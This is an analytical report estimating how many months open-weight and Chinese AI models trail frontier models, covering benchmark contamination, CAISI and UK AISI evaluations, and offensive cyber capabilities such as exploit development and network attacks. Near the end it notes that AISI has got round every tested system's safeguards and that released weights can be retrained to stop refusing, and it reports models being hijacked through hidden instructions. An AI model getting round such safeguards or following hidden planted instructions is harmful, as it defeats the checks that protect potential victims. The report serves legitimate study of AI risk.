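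A cleaner way to detect contamination is to write new questions in the same style as the old ones. When testers did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the score of the Chinese model Yi fell by 8 percentage points, the biggest drop of any model they tried. But SPAR, an AI safety research programme, compared developers' claims with independent results and found that developers in general report scores that are too high. It found no support for the idea that Chinese developers are uniquely untrustworthy. This evidence is thin, because SPAR tracked 447 models and 291 benchmarks but could compare only 194 pairs of results.

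The last cause is saturation, which sets in when the best models solve almost everything on a test. Suppose V4 Pro has a 97% chance of solving each problem in a mathematics competition. If GPT-5.5's odds are fourteen times as high, its chance is 99.8%, so an eight-month lead appears as a gap of less than three percentage points. On OTIS-AIME-2025, which has 30 problems, that is about one problem. A report that uses only such tests will make any good model look as capable as the frontier models.

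### Public and private tests

A comparison of open and closed models from the weeks after V4 Pro's release covers many more tests, with about 110 measurements across eight private and nine public benchmarks. The best open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on the private benchmarks and roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. CAISI's figure for V4 Pro is in line with the private results, and DeepSeek's own estimate is in line with the public results.

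The analysts set a threshold at every 5% on most tests and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek R1 crossed on 20 January 2025, so each of those counts as a lag of 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues got 8.5 months for o1-preview because they required an open model to match its average score over a whole set of tests. R1 fell 12.1 points short, and DeepSeek made up the difference only with an updated version in May 2025.

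Contamination and training for the test are the obvious explanations for the shorter lag on public benchmarks, but the private benchmarks also contain different kinds of task. All three tests that the analysts classed as reasoning were private, so part of the difference may come from the lagging models' weaker reasoning. The scores also come from different sources, and many of the older public results were reported by the developers themselves. The analysts used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to make the first decision on which measurements were fair to include. They overruled it several times, always to include a measurement it had rejected.

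Two features of private testing could exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions from leaking, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use other companies that host the open model. Some of those hosts run the model with subtle faults that lower its scores. A few "private" tests also aren't entirely private for the leaders. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, and testers have sent ARC's questions to closed models through the developers' services. If this inflated the leaders' scores, they crossed thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, which lengthens the measured lag.

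In both the public and private tests, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two groups of tests share no benchmarks, so it is less likely that one odd test produced the pattern.

### Criticism of CAISI's figure

Some of the sharpest criticism of the V4 Pro evaluation came from two people who follow open models closely. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three benchmarks account for the huge difference in ratings, and that each has a problem. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest. PortBench is private to CAISI. And CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They add that on the ECI the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly three to seven months since R1. (The post was mainly Brand's work. He thinks open models are closer to the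 frontier than Lambert does.)

They are right about the three benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their domain that V4 Pro took, so with domains weighted equally, each makes up a fifth of the total. PortBench makes up a tenth. Item response theory increases their influence further, because a task provides the most information about a model's ability when the outcome is uncertain. That information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success, which gives 0.25 at 50% but 0.03 at 97%. The mathematics tests could therefore do little to separate the models, despite their nominal weight of a fifth.

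Giving each domain equal weight is a judgment that statistics cannot prove correct. V4 Pro's lag would probably be shorter if mathematics counted for more, and longer if cybersecurity did. CAISI had also changed its suite by July, dropping ARC-AGI-2 and adding a second cybersecurity test. On that version, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like a model from six months earlier. Some of the difference between that six-month lag and V4 Pro's eight-month lag may be due to the change in the suite rather than to the developers.

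The complaints about individual tests are weaker. V4 Pro tried only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, so CAISI estimated how many of the others the model would have solved, based on its results on the tasks it tried and the known difficulty of the rest. CAISI used the same formula throughout its evaluation. The estimate adds uncertainty but no obvious bias. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used the average score over tasks, and its figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points lower than those of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. CAISI scored all the models in the same way, so its method doesn't clearly favour the American ones.

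Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench's tasks for mistakes or for a style that suits particular models, but publishing the tasks would let developers train for the test. PortBench is the only one of the three disputed benchmarks that depends entirely on trust in CAISI. An outside foundation owns ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public.

Others doubt CAISI's motives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre probably has a political agenda. Its parent department does take sides. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, spoke in its official announcement of ensuring American leadership in AI. Hartford,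 in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused the agency of turning open science into a security scare. Hartford makes AI models himself and presents his view of the agency's motives as opinion. His complaint is also more about how the 2025 report treated security than about how CAISI estimates ability.

CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. This rules out dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but the suite could still lean towards areas where American companies were already strong, such as agents that write software. One of CAISI's charts is also selective, because it shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported alongside only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails. The eight-month estimate uses all nine benchmarks in CAISI's suite.

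The figure is close to the seven-month average from Epoch AI, which is independent of the government, so it doesn't need a political explanation. CAISI's chart also shows the American lead growing over time, which is more open to dispute. The Decoder points out that the gap on the Intelligence Index has been fairly steady, but the comparison of 17 benchmarks supports CAISI on this point.

### Token budgets, agent software and prompts

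A score also depends on how the tester runs the model. In tests where a model works through many steps, CAISI limits how much text it can read and write. The limit is in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads its whole history at each step, so its total input can be far larger than its unique input. If it writes 100,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and has a total input of 10 million, it uses 346,000 weighted tokens. CAISI allowed a million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. A model that needs two million to find the answer fails, so a tight limit favours models that work concisely. A follower's model could appear weaker only because it needs more steps, which may not matter to an attacker with time and cheap computing power.

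The agent software around a model also affects its score. CAISI used a basic loop in which the model issues a command, receives the result and uses it to select the next step. Brand and Lambert argue that this understates what models can do, because developers train them to work inside richer programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code. They would rather test each model with the software and prompts that suit it best. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, software and token limits.

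It isn't clear whether better software would shrink or widen the lag. Using the same set-up for every model is fair in that none gets special help, but it may hold some back more than others. Testing each model at its best is more relevant to risk, since people who want to misuse a model will look for the set-up that works. But it takes far more effort, and the result partly measures the tester's skill.

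The wording of a prompt can also change a model's score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. That drop is larger than the difference between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on any of the three mathematics tests.

Refusals can also lower a score, especially in cybersecurity, because a refusal counts as a failure. In its July tests, CAISI therefore measured the abilities of American models with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off. Tests of the public versions might have shown a shorter lag.

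Sometimes a tester can't run the whole suite. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) based its overall cybersecurity rating on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, all about exploiting flaws in the same piece of browser software. This gives the rating a wider margin of error, but even that margin doesn't account for skills the benchmark leaves out.

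## How far behind different developers run

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier, and the best American open-weight model about six. Figures this recent exist for only a few developers. The last usable measurement of Mistral is more than a year old, and there seems to be none for Cohere or the university groups.

### Open-weight models

Raschka worked out how far behind several well-known open models were on the day their weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November and Amazon's Ergo 175 days in December. The gaps range from roughly two to six months, with no obvious trend. The usual gap is longer, because these figures are for flagship models on release day, when they are least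 far behind.

Epoch AI, whose averages include the days between releases, put the average lag of open models at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch describes the gap as slightly larger than before, but the first average covers January 2023 to October 2025, while the second covers only January to May 2026. A three-month average over almost three years can easily include five-month stretches with an average lag of four months.

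Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September 2026 by fitting trends to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch's, so there is little reason to suspect bias. Mozilla's growth rates are more doubtful. It calculates that the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about a year, but a similar prediction for December 2026, based on Dborin's trend line, failed.

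Gaps in Intelligence Index points are hard to follow over time because Artificial Analysis keeps changing the tests. At the end of April, six developers had a model above 50, according to scores in *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In early June only two did, and by mid-July the number was back to six (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The most likely explanation for the drop is that a harder version of the index lowered everyone's scores.

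Scores from the same version of the tests can be compared. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57, three points behind Claude Fable 5 at 60. In September, on a new version, it scored 44, nine points behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. The gap grew partly because the Claude model was newer and partly because the tests had changed, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

Until Kimi K3, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lag, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline goes further than the measurements, which put Kimi K3 three to four and a half months behind. Zvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Kimi K3 was therefore about as good as earlier Chinese models would have led one to expect.

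### Chinese and American models

In Epoch AI's series, which runs from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat until May 2024. When the series ended, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release, according to scores Epoch published in May.

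The seven-month lag for Chinese models is much longer than the three or four months for open models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Much of the difference comes from the rules for deciding when a model has caught up. In the Chinese series, Epoch treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point, a stricter test than the 5% rule behind the four-month figure. When Epoch tried a stricter rule for open models, their average lag was six months.

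Kimi K3.1 Pro is now both the best Chinese model and the best open one, so its current 93-day lag on the Progress Index applies to both groups. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months under tighter controls on chips and distillation. Nobody has measured a general lag that long since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The article also cites a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch's figure of that size, explained in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for cybersecurity alone.

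### Individual developers

The formula D − T can also give the lag for a developer without a published one, if Epoch's tables include its models. But a single release can make a leading developer appear to be behind. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 149.9 on the ECI, just below the 150.0 that GPT-5 had reached 3.6 months earlier. Ten weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 beat every earlier model. A lag of three or four months on one model is therefore weak evidence that a developer can't lead.

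**Meta.** Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025 with an ECI score of 133.5, a level OpenAI's o1-preview had passed 6.7 months earlier. Meta then went a year without releasing anything better, and by 7 April 2026 its lag had grown to nearly 19 months. The next day it released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI scored at 155.1. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that level in February, so Meta's lag fell to two months. But Muse Spark's score is uncertain. At the low end of Epoch's interval the lag would be 4.6 months, and at the high end the model would have set a record.

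In July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. GPT-5.4 was the first model to reach 51, in March, so Muse Spark 1.1 is about four months behind. This assumes that the June and July scores come from the same version of the index, which is probably true because Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in both months. Muse Wonder, Meta's latest model for outside programmers, has no published lag. It scores 44 on the current index, three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is probably at least three months behind.

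**xAI.** Grok 4 was at or very near the frontier at its release in July 2025. In Epoch's May 2026 table, it beats o3 by less than a fifth of a point, which would make it the best model for the 29 days until GPT-5 came out. In the October 2025 edition, it is slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 days behind. A year later, Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 4.8, released before 9 June, scored 56, and no model had reached 51 before GPT-5.4 in March, so Grok 4.5 was between one and four months behind. There seems to be no published lag for its successors.

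**Amazon.** Ergo was almost six months behind when it was released, although Amazon is far richer than Moonshot. A single release is weak evidence of what Amazon will do next.

**Mistral.** The first Mistral Large was almost a year behind on the ECI. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 was five months behind, and Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, was 7.8 months behind, though the Medium 3 figure is very uncertain. At the low end of the interval Epoch gave in December 2025, Medium 3 was no better than the original GPT-4, which would put it more than two years behind.

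Mistral would have been 17 months behind by February 2026 if judged by Medium 3 alone. That probably exaggerates its lag, because Epoch hasn't scored all of Mistral's newer models. Epoch's May 2026 table lists an August 2025 version of Mistral Medium with no score.

**Cohere and the fully open developers.** Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how far Cohere or the Allen Institute for AI lags behind the leading developers. Epoch's table lists the Allen Institute's Olmo 2 13B without a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Fully open models are at least as far behind as the best open-weight model, but any figure for how much further would be a guess.

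**DeepSeek and Z.ai** have often been further behind than Moonshot. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7.5 months behind on the ECI when it came out in December 2025, and CAISI later estimated a similar gap for its successor, V4 Pro. Z.ai's models from the spring and summer of 2026 were 3.4 to 8 months behind, depending on the model and the tester.

The table gives a recent usable figure for each group or developer. Where no lag has been published, it comes from subtracting release dates.

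| Developer or group | Model or period | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models | January–May 2026, average | ECI | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | September 2026, trend | METR time horizons | 4.4 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
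| Best Chinese models | 2023–2025, average | ECI | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 | CAISI |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | ECI | 8 | scores from Epoch AI |
| Amazon | Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 5.8 | Raschka |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | about 4 | scores from Artificial Analysis |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | 1–4 | scores from Artificial Analysis |
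| Mistral | Medium 3, May 2025 | ECI | 7.8 | scores from Epoch AI |
| Cohere | none | none | unknown | none |
| Fully open developers | none | none | unknown | none |

### Differences between tasks

Followers are closest to the leaders in coding. Kimi K3 placed first in web interfaces and finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. When the testing company vals.ai ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same software for every model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, which is only two months older. But even in coding, the result depends on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro placed first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the same month that the best open model was far behind on FrontierCode, a private benchmark.

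CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, shows how much a single model's lag can vary by task. The model scored 93% on problems from a school mathematics competition, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months old. On graduate-level science questions, it scored three points below GPT-5. It solved 56% of the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4, released in May, so Kimi K2 Thinking was at least five and a half months behind in that kind of work.

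The lag also seems longer for long autonomous tasks, though the evidence is mixed. In METR's tests, the Kimi K2 model that matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out more than eight months after it. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months uses the same kind of data but relies on a fitted trend. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted in 2026 that this Kimi K2 model was still the last Chinese model METR had evaluated. If METR added few open models over the following months, Mozilla had little recent data to fit.

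In visual reasoning, the lag is about seven months. Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. When a skill improves that quickly, a seven-month lag can mean a large difference in performance.

The longest lags appear on tests that few developers pay attention to. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* looked at WeirdML, the test of unusual machine-learning problems, in about August 2025. Open models still hadn't matched o1-preview 11 months after its release. On the better-known tests in the Progress Index, DeepSeek-R1 had taken only 130 days. The WeirdML result is old, and it is only one test. However, it fits the longer lags on private tests in the 17-benchmark comparison, *How far behind are open models?*

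Training for popular tests may explain part of this pattern. Coding is also the most valuable use of these models, so followers may put more effort into it and really be better at it. In that case, the short lag in coding is real but is weak evidence of how far they lag in other skills.

### What fits on one machine

The best open models are free to download, but they need a lot of hardware to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. The configuration Mozilla lists for it uses at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The makers of vLLM, a program for running open models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for heavy use. Mozilla says most people who have the weights of such models lack the means to run them.

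Smaller models are further behind. On the version of the Intelligence Index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40, 23 points below. Kimi K3 was only three points below. Tom's Hardware concludes that the smaller models lag by more than four months but doesn't convert the points into time. Even a single chip can be expensive. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, for example, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming computer has.

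Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models which fit on a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Epoch has listed no update to this finding since then. If it still holds, an individual gets a capability up to a year after the leading developers first release it. A company that can rent a cluster of accelerators gets it in three to six months.

### Typical ranges

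The best open-weight model, currently also the best Chinese one, can reasonably be placed three to six months behind the leading models on general indices. Several measurements using different methods support this range. The main doubt is whether public tests overstate these models' abilities, and eight to ten months is more realistic on private or unfamiliar tests. DeepSeek and Z.ai are usually four to eight months behind, but this estimate is less certain because testers disagree about the same models.

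Recent models from Meta and xAI were one to four months behind when released. Those figures come from a handful of models, and a developer can quickly fall further behind if it stops releasing better ones, as Meta did when its gap reached 19 months in early 2026. The best estimate for Amazon is six months, but it depends entirely on Ergo.

Mistral is plausibly eight months or more behind, though a good recent model missing from Epoch's scores could have shortened its lag. Cohere could be anywhere from a few months to well over a year behind. The fully open academic models are probably about a year or more behind, since they compete mainly with other small models, but no one has measured their lag.

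## The lag in capabilities that could do serious harm

A general index is a poor guide to how far a follower lags in a dangerous skill, because it averages over mathematics, coding, science and office work. Debates about safety mostly concern a few abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or operating for long periods without human control. A follower could be close to the leaders on average but far behind in one of these, or the reverse. Cybersecurity is the only one of the three for which several testers have published estimates of the lag.

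CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shows that a model's lag can be shorter in cybersecurity than overall. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cyber capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model was therefore about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cybersecurity. One likely reason for the difference is PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, which counts towards the overall rating but not the cyber rating. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's earlier tests.

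Being level with a model from February still left GLM-5.2 well behind the best models of July:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |

ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit for each step towards full control.

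### The UK study of open models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is AISI's first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI chose because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it was released.

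The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as cryptography or attacking a website. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical with little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months before it, at all four levels of difficulty. The evidence is thin at the expert level because there are only eight tasks. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

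The second part used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The main one, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

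V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier. V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore at least seven months, so AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates the lag.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. When an attack stalls, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. Both failures matter to an attacker, but only a lack of hacking skill would show a longer lag in cybersecurity itself.

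The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. (AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.)

A low price can make up for some of the lag, because models often do better when they can use more tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking task that models can complete. GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks that take people 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus put the doubling time for task length at 5.7 months, so five times as many tokens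 brought the same gain as ten months of progress. An open model might not gain as much. GLM-5.2 completed less than half of the attack in the network test, despite a budget of 100 million tokens.

AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it did little to get the best performance out of them. It warns against drawing conclusions from these results about other dangerous capabilities, or about whether open models will soon match the large advances seen in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

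### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and found that it was better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the best American models. They didn't convert the difference into months.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. (CAISI had reported 21% for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier.) But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The best models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's 32% came entirely from partial credit for earlier steps, so its average score makes it look closer to the frontier than it was in the ability that matters most to an attacker.

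Kimi K3 might occasionally achieve arbitrary code execution despite its 41 failures, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 41. But the difference between 0 and 20 successes is far too large to be luck. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, often achieved arbitrary code execution. Kimi K3 came out 100 days later, so the lag in this skill was already more than three months and still growing.

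The network test gave a more mixed result. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four public closed models had already done so, the two most reliable in six and seven attempts out of ten.

Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 65%, so even an unreliable model could be useful to someone who can keep trying. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the end. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and has already given it access.

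### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The lag also varies between cybersecurity tasks. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then develop an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Open models seem much closer to the leading models at finding flaws than at developing exploits.

The security company Semgrep tested models on one common type of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a record they request. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines how many flaws a model finds with how many of its reports are correct. The best Claude model scored 37%, even though it ran inside Anthropic's own coding software. GLM-5.2 had no measurable lag on this test, though its lead was small and the test covered only one type of flaw. But in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Semgrep's co-founder Drew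 Dennison said that no open model was close to Mythos at generating exploits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) comes to a similar view by looking at a leading developer's model. Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but it is less clear whether it was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

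Epoch built a version of the ECI from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to track cyber capabilities. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, so the index mainly measures attacking skill. In October 2026, Barry reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model on this index, matching the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further post-training. It reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. That would put GLM-5.3 just below Mythos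 Preview, which was four months older. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 matches the British and American institutes' figure, which makes the new claim more believable. But ExploitBench is public, so Z.ai could have trained the model for that kind of task.

Counting Epoch's six-to-seven-month lag back from GLM-5.3's release in August puts it level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Counting back from the October report puts it level with those of mid-March to mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. The later dates fit the other evidence better, because GLM-5.2 had already matched the models of February and GLM-5.3 seems a good deal stronger. That would mean GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind at release.

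GLM-5.3 can also attack software that people use every day. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Because the model started from the published fixes, the result is stronger evidence that it can exploit flaws than that it can find unknown ones.

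How much harm follows when an open model reaches this level is a separate question. In early autumn, Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview "by all measures" and that little had changed since its release. He revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. He still largely stands by it but is no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what is coming. He points out that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

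### Whether the cyber lag narrowed in 2026

The lag seems to have shrunk, based on AISI's own figures. It was 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in the July 2026 study. The other estimates come from different tests, so they can't simply be combined into one trend.

| Open model or period | Measure | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
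| Released January–September 2025 | AISI's cyber tests | 6–10 | AISI |
| Models up to early 2026 | Lyptus's task lengths | 5.7 | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI's narrow tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI's main network test | at least 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's narrow tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's main network test | nearly 7 | AISI |
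| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's cyber rating | about 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 | Barry |

A lag in months can shrink just because the leaders are improving faster, since they then cover the same difference in ability in less time. That may explain part of AISI's result. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate predates both open models in the July study. If the same pace held throughout, a lag of 6 to 10 months would mean that the leaders could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as the open models could, and a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On that assumption, the open models caught up somewhat, though AISI hasn't published the 2025 results in enough detail for others to check.

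But the short lag measured in July doesn't reflect the leaders' advances in April, which had made the gap in ability large. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from November and February, and a lag measured against earlier models doesn't change when the frontier jumps ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

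At their old pace, open models would have had to make up those seven months as well as their existing lag of 4 to 7 months, so they would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its launch, between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to matching it much sooner, though the best evidence for this is Z.ai's own ExploitBench score and one reading of Epoch's index.

Most likely, the cyber lag narrowed modestly between 2025 and mid-2026 and has not clearly narrowed since. The claim that it only looked narrower before the April jump is partly right, because the July study could not show how quickly open models would match that jump. The claim would be fully right if GLM-5.3 turned out only to match February's models. An independent test of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on the same private tasks would do much to settle this.

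The cyber lag can also be shorter or longer than the general one, depending on the source. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. In Epoch AI's figures, open models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity but an average of four months behind on the general index. Under Epoch's stricter rule, the general lag is six months, which removes most of that difference.

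### Safeguards

CAISI compares models with the American models' outer safeguards switched off, but the public uses versions that block many of the same requests. An open model that is months behind may therefore give someone without special access more help with an attack than the best closed model will.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused on ten exploit development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint tests, and safeguards did little to hinder AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. However, GLM-5.2 resisted outsiders' attempts to hijack it through hidden instructions better than other open models, though less well than the American ones.

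These tests show how a model behaves as released, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Closed models aren't secure either. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, though for some kinds of request this now takes far more expert effort than it used to.

### Biology and autonomous operation

Comparable measurements of the lag in biology are hard to find. The closest result in CAISI's assessment is that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. This is a finding about safeguards, because CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A model could therefore score high while giving useless advice.

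GLM-5.2 scored within five percentage points of GPT-5.5 on two sets of difficult science questions that include biology. But exam questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work, and both models scored above 90% on one of the two sets, which leaves little room for a gap to show.

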